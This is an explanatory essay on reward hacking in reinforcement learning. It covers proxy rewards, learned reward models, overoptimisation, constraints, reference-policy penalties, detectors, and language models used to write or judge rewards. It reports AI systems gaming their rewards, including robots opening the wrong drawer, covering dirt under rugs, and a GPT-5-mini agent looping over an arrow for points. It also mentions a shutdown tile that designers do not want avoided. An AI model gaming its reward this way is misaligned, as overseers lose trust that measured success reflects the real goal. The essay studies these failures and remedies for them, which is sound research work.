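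Software that judges images can make a similar mistake. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a robot policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Its reward came from Robometer, a model that scores camera images of a robot against a written instruction. At the start, the policy opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the upper one in 14.1%. Training on Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points, which a developer who watched only the success rate would have missed. When the reward came from the simulator's own check of the drawer, the success rate rose by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6.

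Luo and colleagues explain this by noting that training makes an outcome more frequent if it scores above the average of the attempts it can replace. Most failed attempts achieve little and score low, while opening the wrong drawer looks like progress, so it can become more frequent without scoring higher than opening the right one. They used this rule to predict which of three cube arrangements would lead a stacking policy to learn to stack the wrong cube. Training raised the rate of that error from 20% to 69% in the predicted arrangement and did not raise it in the other two.

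Their remedy works like the white lines. They redraw the images of each attempt with every object that the instruction does not name back in its original place, so moving the wrong drawer earns no reward. On a physical robot, the policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of 120 trials before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.8% after training on the corrected images. The policies had all trained in simulation, where redrawing a scene is easy.

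### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers can also keep their written reward and have the robot interpret it less literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward as good evidence of what the designer wants in the situations she had in mind when writing it, and poor evidence of what she wants elsewhere. In the paper's example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She tests the robot on maps of grass and dirt, but after deployment it comes across lava. Her reward doesn't penalise lava, so a robot that follows the reward literally may drive straight through.

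Inverse reward design works out which true rewards could have led Alice to write what she wrote. It assumes that

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return in the training situations)

where the return is that of the behaviour the written reward produces, and β expresses how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. Suppose a lava cell could be worth −10, 0 or +10, all equally likely beforehand. No training map contains lava, so the three values predict the same return there and remain equally likely. The robot then plans for the worst case. If crossing one lava cell saves three steps that cost a point each, the worst case is a net loss of seven points, so the robot goes round.

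Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps included 5% lava. A robot using inverse reward design entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally. The same was true in a test of reward hacking, where two sensors gave matching readings for every cell in training but differed on lava, which one of them read as the target. In a harder version, the robot received 50 raw numbers for each cell and no label for lava. It still avoided lava when the written reward was a weighted sum of those numbers. All methods did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier whose only labels were dirt, grass and target, so that it had to label lava as one of them.

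In the simpler tests the researchers drew the written reward at random, and in the harder ones they picked it themselves, so we can learn little from the results about the mistakes designers make in practice. A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. Inverse reward design assumes that the written reward works well in the situations the designer wrote it for, so it protects against rewards that fail in new situations but not against a hack that was already possible in training. At the junction, policy D gives the highest mean speed in the traffic the city had in mind, so inverse reward design would take the reward as evidence that the city wants something like D.

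### Overoptimisation

A reward model is least reliable on behaviour that nobody has judged, and training can lead the policy to such behaviour. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models, either by reinforcement learning or by drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest score (best-of-n).

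The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

d × (α − β × d)

where d measures how far the answers have moved from those of the initial policy. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d is 2 and is back where it started when d is 4. Gao and colleagues found this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then held for n up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar formula with log d in place of the second d.

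In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data and larger reward models raised the gold score. They compared only two policy sizes, and the larger policy did not overoptimise more, unlike the larger traffic networks that Pan and colleagues trained.

If a reward model's errors were only random and well-behaved, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better on average in that data, and a policy that has learned this may keep lengthening its answers after the extra length stops improving them.

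An obvious remedy is to collect new judgements of the policy's latest behaviour. Gao and colleagues calculated that if reinforcement learning covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by β × d × log k. Each doubling of the number of stages therefore adds about 0.69βd. They did not test this by experiment, and the calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage.

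Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy should move when the reward model has learned from M comparisons. In their model, the gain in true reward grows at most with the square root of either the KL divergence or log M, whichever is smaller. Doubling the limit set by a thousand comparisons would therefore take roughly a trillion. Their experiments with language models fit this pattern closely. However, the proof assumes that designers choose the pairs without knowledge of the true rewards, so it does not cover comparisons chosen from the behaviour of an improving policy.

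### Robots that search against a learned reward

The closest equivalent for control is *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026), in which simulated robots use the reward model to plan, not to train a policy. At each step, the planner takes the next 20 actions from a policy trained to imitate recorded behaviour and generates 256 random variations of that sequence. It scores the variations with the reward model, averages them with more weight on those that score higher, and carries out the first action of the average. A harder search gives the top scores more weight.

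The table gives true returns, which are available to the planner only in the second row. A program with access to the true reward made the synthetic comparisons, with some errors, and one of the two researchers made the human ones.

| Controller | Running robot, 2,000 crowd comparisons | Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic | Opening a drawer, 300 human | Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
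| Copied policy, no search | 412 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Hard search, true reward | 980 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |
| Gentle search, reward model | 480 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Hard search, reward model | 262 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Hard search, five cautious reward models | 295 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Search limited by a check on 100 pairs | 357 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

Hard search works well with the true reward but badly with a learned one. As search got harder, though, performance did not always follow the curve that Gao and colleagues found. Two walking and running robots first improved and then got worse, the drawer and plate tasks got worse from the start, and a window-opening task improved throughout. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* explains why the shape can vary. For instance, a proxy that was wrong by the same amount for every behaviour would still rank them correctly, so optimising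 it would do no harm.

The reward model trained on the person's choices was the most accurate of all on new pairs, which is the usual test, but under hard search the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. The choices agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs that the person could decide. Bakshi and Bose attribute the failure partly to 55 pairs that the person could not tell apart, because the planner has to choose between plans that are just as close.

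Only some of these failures are reward hacking. With synthetic comparisons, the robot arm parked in a corner that the training data had never covered, and the reward model's score for the run rose sharply as the true return fell. With human comparisons, the arm pulled about ten centimetres short of the handle, and both the model's score and the true return fell. Bakshi and Bose think the planner kept choosing plans that looked good at first, then abandoning them when it planned again.

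Designers often train an ensemble of reward models and lower the score where the models disagree. With five models, this fixed the drawer task with synthetic comparisons but helped little elsewhere. The models were trained on the same comparisons and shared mistakes, so their disagreement understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8. Reward models from different sources can share mistakes too. In the experiments by Luo and colleagues, training with a second model, RoboReward-8B, also led the robot to open the wrong drawer.

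**Checking the planner's own choices.** Bakshi and Bose also ranked 100 pairs of the planner's own candidate plans by true return, and weakened the search more when the reward model agreed less with this ranking. With this check, the robot succeeded in every run of the drawer and plate tasks, though it never did better than the copied policy. In the human column, the planner stopped searching altogether. A real robot would need a person to rank the pairs, and someone who also supplied the original comparisons can miss the same errors again. The drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs when one person did both, compared with 10 of 10 when the other researcher ranked the pairs.

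Collecting judgements on the planner's own runs helped most. When half of the 500 synthetic comparisons came from those runs, hard search on the drawer task scored 834 instead of 504. Adding the cautious ensemble raised the score to 975, about as good as with 2,000 comparisons collected in advance and better than the copied policy. In earlier work on the game Pong, Christiano and colleagues found that when they collected all judgements at the beginning, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies.

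Bakshi and Bose tried fresh judgements only on the drawer task, and most of their figures are averages of ten simulated runs. Other recent work on control changes how comparisons are chosen or used. *OPRIDE* (2026) uses comparisons to find the best behaviour, since knowing exactly how bad two poor behaviours are does not help choose a policy. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, combine several specialised reward models when annotators contradict one another, and report more reliable policies than with a single model on walking and manipulation tasks. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers the reward during training wherever annotators disagree.

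### Whether a learned reward avoids local optima

A learned reward can help a policy that has stopped improving. On the simulated robots, policies trained on 1,400 synthetic comparisons did slightly better than policies trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model rewards behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, which amounts to reward shaping. The preference for any progress in Enduro had the same effect. But this shaping doesn't come from a potential function, so it could change which policy is best. In the Atari games Space Invaders and Breakout, policies trained on synthetic comparisons never caught up with those trained on the game's score.

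The learned reward depends heavily on what the evaluator knows. In Mountain Car, a person who understands the task would prefer a clip in which the car backs up the opposite hill to gain speed. Without that understanding, a person would prefer the clip in which the car is closer to the goal, and the resulting reward would teach the car to stop partway up the slope. At the junction, an evaluator who watched both streets for long enough might judge by the slower street, and a reward learned from those choices could lead the learner from B to C.

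An evaluator can only choose between behaviours the policy has produced. If the car never drives up the opposite hill, no clip shows it, and even an expert's choices will not teach the car to do it.

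## Constraints and limits on optimisation

A reward function, whether hand-written or learned, is unlikely to match the true objective everywhere. Some designers therefore use an imperfect reward and limit what the policy can do to increase it. They can cap an unwanted behaviour, penalise the policy for deviating from a trusted policy, lower the reward where they have reason to doubt it, or monitor training for signs of hacking.

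In constrained reinforcement learning, the learner maximises its return while keeping a second total, called the cost, below a limit K. At the junction, the city could keep mean speed as the reward and require at least 15 km/h on the side street. Policy D would break the rule, and C would score highest of the permitted policies. Slowing the side street from 32 km/h towards 15 could still raise the reward, because each km/h lost there lowers the mean by only 0.1. The minimum therefore has to be a speed that is acceptable to the city.

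A common way to enforce a limit on cost is to subtract λ × cost from the reward, raising λ when the policy exceeds the limit and lowering λ when the cost is below the limit. If the designers fix λ in advance, training no longer enforces the limit, and the penalty is just one more term in a new proxy reward.

### Dirt under the rug

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests a fixed penalty of this kind. A simulated robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of which contain dirt and one a bin. It has 40 steps in which it can vacuum up dirt, drop it in the bin or cover it with a rug, carrying only one piece at a time. The proxy reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts clean-looking cells, which number 20 at the start and 24 at most. The true objective is the number of pieces that reach the bin.

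Osei trained one agent on changes in the sensor reading. It covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none, finishing with a reading of 23. A constrained agent also lost 2 points for each piece it covered, and 2 more if it was still carrying dirt at the end. It delivered two pieces and covered none, and also finished with a reading of 23.

Osei's cost counts 1 for each covered piece and 1 for a piece still in the robot's hands when time runs out. Each piece of dirt can end up in one of four ways:

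| Outcome for one piece | Gain in proxy | True objective | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered to the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Covered with a rug | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Picked up and never delivered | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Left alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the first number is the sum of the other two. Adding up the four pieces gives an identity that holds for any policy on this grid:

gain in proxy = deliveries + cost

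For the constrained agent, this is 3 = 2 + 1. For the proxy-only agent, Osei reports 2 = 0 + 2, but a reading of 23 would be a gain of 3, so one of those figures seems to be wrong.

The identity explains why the penalty is so well aimed. Ignoring discounting and the shaping rewards that both agents received, the constrained agent's total reward is the proxy gain minus twice the cost, which equals deliveries minus the cost. With a penalty of 1 instead of 2, it would equal the number of deliveries. Osei emphasises that the agent never received the true reward, but anyone who can calculate both the proxy and this cost can subtract the cost from the proxy to get the true reward.

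An owner with only the cheap sensor could not write down this cost, because it depends on knowing what lies under the rugs. Osei could because the grid allows only two ways to cheat and both were known. If the robot could also sweep dirt under the bin, doing so would raise the sensor reading without changing deliveries or cost, so the penalty would not discourage it. *Correlated Proxies* likewise objects that constrained learning in general moves the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints and weights.

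The cheating also did not stop completely. Osei writes that the final policy neither conceals nor abandons dirt, but a cost of 1 with no dirt covered means the robot was still holding a piece at the end. Discounting may be one reason. A robot that picks up dirt 30 steps before the end gains 1 point immediately, while Osei's discount factor of 0.95 reduces the later penalty to 2 × 0.95³⁰ = 0.43. The agent also could not learn to hurry near the deadline, because the network's input doesn't include the time left.

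Demonstrations also account for much of the improvement. Recordings of genuine cleaning made up half of every training batch for the constrained agent. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote these recordings, and performance on the true objective fell back towards that of the proxy-only agent. The constrained agent also trained for 800 episodes, compared with 500 for the proxy-only agent. Osei used one fixed layout for all training and testing and makes no claim about other layouts.

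Osei derives a stronger guarantee for a hard limit. If the software blocked the offending actions or ended the episode once the cost reached K, deliveries could never fall more than K short of the proxy gain. Osei has not trained an agent this way. A robot that never moved would also satisfy the guarantee, because its proxy gain, cost and delivery count would all be zero.

### Staying near a trusted policy

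Designers who cannot list the hacks in advance can penalise a policy for behaving unlike a reference policy they trust. The method relies on people choosing proxies that track the goal under ordinary behaviour. For example, someone might choose mean speed as a measure of good traffic because higher speeds go with shorter journeys in ordinary driving.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan define reward hacking relative to a reference policy. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations the reference policy encounters and the actions it takes there, weighted by how often they occur. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on such a proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. Under this definition, the negative of the true reward is not a proxy, and a mediocre policy is not a hack if it has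 a higher true return than the reference policy. The proxy and the true reward may still disagree by any amount in situations that the reference policy never encounters. One example is a car that stops on the ramp and never merges, which human drivers hardly ever do.

If r is the correlation, the researchers prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Gains in proxy and true return are relative to the reference policy, in units of each reward's standard deviation under that policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the new policy's mix of situations and actions differs from the reference's. Suppose the correlation r between the proxy and true rewards is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 0.4. If χ² is 0.25, the true return rises by at least (0.4 − 0.3) / 0.8 = 0.125 standard deviations. If χ² is 1, the lower bound is (0.4 − 0.6) / 0.8 = −0.25, so the new policy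 may be worse than the reference. Training therefore maximises the proxy return minus a multiple of √χ², and the multiple is larger when the correlation is weaker.

The χ² divergence is especially sensitive to increases in situations that were rare before. If one situation grows from 10% of the time to 20%, and the others keep their relative proportions, χ² is 0.11. If it grows from 0.1% to 10%, χ² is 9.8, almost 90 times as large. The KL divergence, which developers of language models usually use to limit drift, is only about eight times as large in the second case as in the first.

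Language-model training also compares only the actions. This makes no difference for a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt, because its answers don't affect which prompt comes next. In a control task, small differences in action add up. A car heading one degree to the left of the reference's course acts almost identically at every moment, but after 100 metres it is 1.7 metres to the side. In the glucose task, a policy gave only slightly less insulin than the reference, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. The researchers prove that, in general, almost no limit on actions alone can guarantee anything about the true return.

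Calculating χ² directly is infeasible for a large task, so a method called ORPO trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell the two policies' experience apart. The discriminator's output provides an estimate of how many times as often the new policy reaches a situation than the other policy does, and ORPO lowers the reward as that ratio rises.

The researchers tested ORPO on three of the tasks that Pan and colleagues built, and on a gridworld where a robot waters tomatoes but can stand in a sprinkler from which all the tomatoes look watered. They also tried the chi-squared penalty on a language model. The table gives the median true return of five runs, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

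| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no limit | Proxy, limit on actions | Proxy, limit on situations and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same as limit on actions | Not trained |

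Without a limit, every policy ended up worse than its reference. Limiting situations and actions together improved on the reference in all four control tasks, while limiting actions alone did not in the epidemic and glucose tasks. The best limit varied by task. Limiting situations alone did better than limiting both in the epidemic task but barely beat the reference in traffic.

These results are for the best penalty strength, which the researchers chose by looking at the true return. In practice, designers would not know the true return or r. In the glucose task, the true objective is the patient's health and the proxy is the cost of treatment, whereas Pan and colleagues chose the reverse. A policy that spends more on insulin to keep a patient healthy could therefore count as a hack in one study and a success in the other.

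### Preparing for the worst reward

Liu and colleagues consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy over the reference policy's experience, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them.

Any reward in this set is r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times a component unrelated to the proxy in that experience, once all are on the same scale. The worst one has its unrelated component as low as possible in the situations that the new policy has moved into. If g is the proxy gain, the worst-case gain works out as

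r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

With the earlier figures (r = 0.8, g = 0.4, χ² = 0.25), this is 0.32 − 0.18 = 0.14. Because this is the exact worst case, it is slightly higher than the 0.125 that the ORPO formula guarantees.

A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known quantities, such as commuting time, acceleration and the distance between cars. This rules out absurd rewards that would make the policy too cautious. Designers can also use the worst-case weights to see which quantity the policy is most likely to sacrifice.

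Liu and colleagues trained both versions on traffic and epidemic control, with five runs for each setting. They also trained the general version on glucose control and a language model task. Both versions had better worst-case returns than ORPO and were competitive on the true reward. When Liu and colleagues scored the traffic and epidemic policies on 1,000 random weightings, the general version had the highest average and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. The weighted-sum version lost its advantage when the true reward included a quantity missing from the proxy.

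The better worst-case result is expected, since only that method was trained for it. The worst-case scores also exclude any run in which the policy reached a situation the reference policy never met, and the frequency of such situations is reported separately. The formula does not cover these situations, because the worst reward there could be arbitrarily bad. Liu and colleagues found that ORPO's policies still visited some of them because the discriminator had too little training. More training greatly reduced the visits, so ORPO's protection depends on how well the discriminator, a neural network, recognises rare events.

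Someone must still choose r. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return, a method that doesn't require knowing the true reward. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

### Distrusting uncertain rewards

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (UARD) needs no reference policy. It trains five estimates of each action's value and collects reward ratings from three simulated annotators. With the settings used, the learner ranks actions by

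average value / (1 + disagreement among estimates + disagreement among annotators)

The score is an action's value divided by one plus the total disagreement. An action worth 20 with a disagreement of 4 scores 4, while an action worth 8 with a disagreement of 0.2 scores 6.7, so the learner prefers the second. When values are negative, the formula fails because uncertainty raises the score of a bad action. An action worth −6 with a disagreement of 2 scores −2 and beats an action that is certain to be worth −3.

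In the main test, a learner crosses a 10 × 10 grid to a goal worth 10 points. Three trap cells give 4 points per visit, although the true objective penalises them, and each step loses 0.1 points. Over the last 100 episodes, an ordinary Q-learning network visited traps 4,290 times, while UARD visited them 274 times, or 93.6% fewer. Constrained Policy Optimization, which enforces a limit on a separate cost, visited them 4,301 times, which suggests that a limit helps little if it doesn't cover the hack.

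The simulated annotators made the task easier. One annotator's ratings were five times as noisy at the traps as elsewhere, so disagreement marked the cells that the learner had to avoid. Real evaluators may all be fooled by the same trick, as with the grasping robot, and then they don't disagree. The figures are also hard to reconcile. Another table for the same grid size shows trap visits falling from 141 to 10. On a smaller grid, the paper reports a gap of 3.2 between observed and true return, but the two returns it lists, 9.1 and −4.0, are 13.1 apart.

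### Alarms during training

A developer can also watch for signs of hacking during training. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) presents six detectors. One compares the proxy return with the true return, and another checks whether the two stop moving together within an episode. The others look for odd reward patterns, unusual sequences of actions, scores far outside the normal range and interference with the code that computes the reward.

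In one study, researchers collected 15,247 episodes from 15 environments and five learning algorithms. Three experts labelled 2,156 of them and found reward hacking in 21.3% of the labelled episodes. The detectors' precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 78.4%, and their recall, the share of hacks they caught, was 81.7%. If those rates held over the whole labelled set, the detectors would catch about 375 of 459 hacks and raise about 103 false alarms. The best general-purpose anomaly detector had a precision of 72.4% and a recall of 67.1%.

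The detectors' precision depends on how common hacking is. Three of the environments were built to provoke it, and ordinary training may contain far less. If 1% of episodes were hacks and the detectors made mistakes at the same rates, about seven in eight alarms would be false.

The two detectors that mattered most both need the true objective as input. A team that can measure the true objective during training hardly needs a detector, because it can log that measurement or train on it. The detector for unusually high scores could flag a real breakthrough as reward hacking.

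For the other 13,091 episodes, the detectors supplied the labels, which Shihab and colleagues acknowledge is circular. With ten runs of each combination, or 750 runs in total, the sample contains about 20 episodes per run. Hacking is supposed to emerge between episodes 200 and 800, so the researchers would have had to pick episodes out of much longer runs.

They also tested a combination of changes to the reward, limits on behaviour and adversarial training, which cut reward hacking by 54.6% and lowered performance by 9.1%. They expect developers to settle for a 30–40% reduction in hacking in safety-critical uses to avoid losing performance.

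### When a limit blocks improvement

Like early stopping, a limit that keeps a policy away from hacks can also keep it away from better behaviour. Suppose the trusted policy at the junction, B, gives the side street exactly 20 seconds of green every four minutes. Policy D, a hack, keeps the side street at red for longer than B ever does. Policy C, an improvement, ends the green after ten seconds, which B also never does. Both have an infinite χ² divergence relative to B, so a learner that must stay near B can reach neither, and the limit makes B a local optimum.

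Constraints can also block improvements that require no new behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* proves that for any correlation between 0 and 1, there is a task in which some policy beats the reference policy on both the proxy and true rewards without doing anything new, but the guaranteed gain is never above zero. In the example for r = 0.5, each unit of movement towards the better action adds 0.82 to the proxy term and at least 1 to the penalty, so a learner that follows the formula stays at the reference policy. The epidemic results look like a milder case, since the best constrained policy closed only about a fifth of the gap between the reference and a policy trained on the true reward.

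In the cleaning gridworld, the constrained agent loses a net point for covering a piece of dirt and nothing for leaving it alone. Delivering a piece takes a long sequence of correct moves. An agent that explores at random will cover dirt far more often than it delivers any, so it may learn to do nothing, like the beginner driver who faces a realistic penalty for crashes. The demonstrations supplied the successful deliveries that random exploration would rarely have produced.

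UARD probably got stuck in this way. On the large grid, it had mostly stopped visiting the traps, but it can't have reached the goal very often. Its average reward per episode was only 1.23. Its remaining trap visits added about 11 points per episode and step penalties removed at most 8, so it would have averaged at least 13 if it had reached the goal every time. In a test with a simulated walking robot, the paper treats returns of about 350 as a sign of exploits because a reference policy with smoother movements scored 108. By that standard, a robot that had learned to walk much faster without exploiting the reward would also be suspect.

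Keeping a policy close to a reference policy can also help it find better behaviour. In the tomato gridworld, a policy trained this way on the flawed proxy scored 9.17 on the true reward. A policy trained on the true reward scored 8.54, so it had not found the best behaviour for that reward. Starting from a decent reference probably kept the first policy among useful behaviours.

The quality and variety of the reference therefore matter a great deal. *Correlated Proxies* proves that if the reference is nearly optimal, a policy with a non-negative guaranteed gain is nearly optimal too. At the junction, the city could use as its reference a mixture of ordinary signal plans, some with short greens and some with short intervals. The optimiser could then reach policy C, but an hour of red on the side street would still be unlike any plan in the mixture.

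## Supplying the missing social knowledge

A penalty for hiding dirt, or a minimum speed for the side street, contains only the knowledge its designer thought to include. Large language models could supply broader context because they are trained on human writing, which is full of traffic rules, complaints about long red lights and stories about people caught cheating. If controllers misbehave because they lack such knowledge, connecting them to a language model should help.

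The argument that blames reward hacking on missing context rests on two premises: the learner knows nothing about its task except the numerical reward, and anything the reward omits has no weight in training. The first premise is false of a language model, but the second still holds. If ignorance is the main cause of reward hacking, a well-informed system should hack much less than an ignorant one trained on the same reward. If the reward is the main cause, the well-informed system should also hack, perhaps more skilfully.

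### Rewards written by a language model

Eureka, a system that NVIDIA researchers published in 2023, uses GPT-4 to write rewards for simulated robots. GPT-4 receives the simulator's source code and a short description of the task, and writes several reward functions as programs. Eureka trains a policy on each one and sends GPT-4 a summary of how each term of the reward changed during training. GPT-4 then rewrites the most promising reward, and the cycle repeats. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) reports that Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on most tasks. But Eureka compares its rewards using a measure of success that a person wrote beforehand, so GPT-4 does not have to decide what counts as good behaviour.

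Cardenoso and Caarls's LEARN-Opt leaves that decision to the language model as well. It starts from a plain-English description of the robot and an objective such as "Open the cabinet door". A small, cheap model, GPT-4.1-nano, writes eight rewards in each of five rounds. It also writes three evaluation programs, which examine records of the trained robots' movements and choose the best reward by majority vote.

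Cardenoso and Caarls ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times each on five simulated tasks and compared the results with the simulator's default rewards.

| Task | Measure of success | Best of ten LEARN-Opt runs |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Angle of the pole | Better than the stock reward |
| Hovering with a quadcopter | Distance from the target | Slightly behind Eureka, within the margin of error |
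| Running on four legs | Forward speed | Better than the stock reward |
| Running on two legs | Forward speed | Slightly behind Eureka, and neither consistently beat the stock reward |
| Opening a cabinet with a robot arm | Time steps with the drawer open | Far better than the stock reward and Eureka, which almost completely failed |

For both systems, the average of the ten runs was worse than the stock reward on every task. Cardenoso and Caarls picked the best of the ten using the measures in the table, which they had written themselves. LEARN-Opt is meant for people who have no such measures, so they would need another way to pick the best run.

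These measures cover only the task score, so they would not reveal most hacks. A robot that cartwheeled quickly would score as well on forward speed as one that ran. The tasks also involve no laws or bystanders, so the language model contributed knowledge of robots and physics, which helps more with stalled learning than with hacking.

### A language model as traffic judge

Traffic signals affect people with competing interests. In *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026), Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic trained a controller for one simulated junction on a reward model, much as Christiano and colleagues had done, but with GPT-4.1-nano as the judge instead of humans. It read text descriptions of two segments of traffic, assessed each on every objective, then chose one or answered that it was unsure.

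The instructions were to lower carbon emissions with little or no loss of throughput, the number of vehicles that get through the junction. For comparison, Zhao and colleagues trained controllers on a weighted sum of the two objectives, trying nine weights and keeping the best. The controller trained on machine judgements had similar throughput but emitted about 65 grams of carbon dioxide per second, compared with 60 for the best weighted-sum controller. It did better than controllers trained on either objective alone. Each run used about 20,000 judgements, which cost 10 to 20 US cents in total, and the software discarded the 44% that were uncertain.

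In a second test, traffic was equally heavy in both directions and only the instructions changed. An instruction to balance the two directions produced nearly equal throughput. An instruction to prioritize the north–south road because buses used it raised that road's share to 58%, and an instruction to give it high throughput because of possible emergency vehicles raised its share to 77%.

Plain language can therefore steer a controller without anyone adjusting weights, but the last instruction also shows a risk. The controller's inputs were the current light, whether the minimum green had passed, and the density and queue in each lane. None of these showed whether an ambulance was present, so the controller favoured the north–south road all the time. About 1,400 vehicles an hour arrived on each road, and the north–south road could not release more vehicles than arrived. If it carried 77%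 of the traffic, the east–west road released at most 1,400 × 23/77, or about 420 an hour, leaving nearly 1,000 an hour stuck.

Zhao and colleagues measured throughput and emissions but did not test separately for hacking. The judge is given a description of the traffic, and their example lists densities, queues, vehicles served and carbon emitted, but not how long anyone has waited. A judge with only that information could not identify a very long red light as a problem.

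### A language model that overrules the controller

Pang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ILLM-TSC*, left the reward unchanged and had GPT-4 review the controller's decisions before they reached the traffic lights. They trained an ordinary controller to reduce average waiting time at a simulated junction. Every five seconds, the controller proposes which movements should get a green light. GPT-4 receives the proposal with a description of the traffic, including any emergency vehicles, and either accepts it or replaces it. If GPT-4 fails three times to answer in the required format, the controller's proposal is used.

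With GPT-4 in control, vehicles in normal conditions waited 11.9% less than under ADLight, a controller trained by reinforcement learning. Emergency vehicles waited 62.9% less than under SARL-TSC, which gives them no priority, but 13% longer than under EMVLight, which is designed for them. When a fifth of the sensor readings were lost and the rest were noisy, vehicles waited 17.5% less than under ADLight, partly because GPT-4 could recognise that data were missing and disregard the controller's advice.

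Some of this gain comes from extra information. GPT-4's instructions listed the lanes with emergency vehicles, but the controller under it did not have this information. A simple rule that gave those lanes a green light might have achieved much of the same effect, but Pang and colleagues did not compare against one. They measured travel time, waiting time and speed, and did not look for reward hacking.

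The study's most informative test varied GPT-4's instructions in a scenario where an ambulance or similar vehicle was waiting in a less busy lane. With basic instructions, GPT-4's answer mentioned the vehicle but confused the signal phases. When Pang and colleagues also asked for step-by-step reasoning, the answer acknowledged the vehicle but still recommended the busiest direction. GPT-4 let the vehicle through only when they added that emergency vehicles have priority. It could almost certainly have stated that rule if asked, but it did not apply the rule until the designers wrote it down. They had thought of ambulances in advance, so we can learn little from the test about situations that nobody foresaw.

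GPT-4 also wasn't trained on the controller's reward, which probably protects its judgement. If letting an ambulance through saves it 30 seconds but makes 20 other cars each wait five seconds longer, total waiting rises by 70 seconds. Training GPT-4 to reduce average waiting time would therefore discourage it from helping the ambulance, although it could still recite the rule. Pang and colleagues did not try this, but other researchers have trained language models directly on flawed rewards.

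### Agents that have read about cheating

The AI Safety Gridworlds are small games that DeepMind researchers published in 2017. Some have two scores, the reward the agent receives and a hidden score that measures what the designers want. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) had language models play them as text. The models received the grid and the available moves, but no explanation of the goal.

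In Boat Race, arrows mark the direction of a circuit, and an agent earns reward for crossing them in that direction. It can also keep earning reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow. GPT-5-mini fell into this loop and continued even after mentioning the back-and-forth movement in its written reasoning.

| Model | Told to complete laps? | Reward received | Hidden score (best about 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
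| GPT-5-mini | No | 9.43 | 12.66 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | No | −19.94 | −9.06 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Yes | 6.82 | 21.96 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | No | 24.07 | 48.42 |

Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct the goal closed more than half of the gap to the best hidden score, so missing knowledge did matter. Çağatan and Zhao put more weight on the remaining gap, and on Qwen3-235B-Thinking doing better without being told the goal. That model probably inferred the goal from the arrows.

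A good hidden score can also come from a misunderstanding. In another game, a tile may shut the agent down, and the designers don't want the agent to avoid it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 on that game because it mistook the tile for an object to collect and walked into it.

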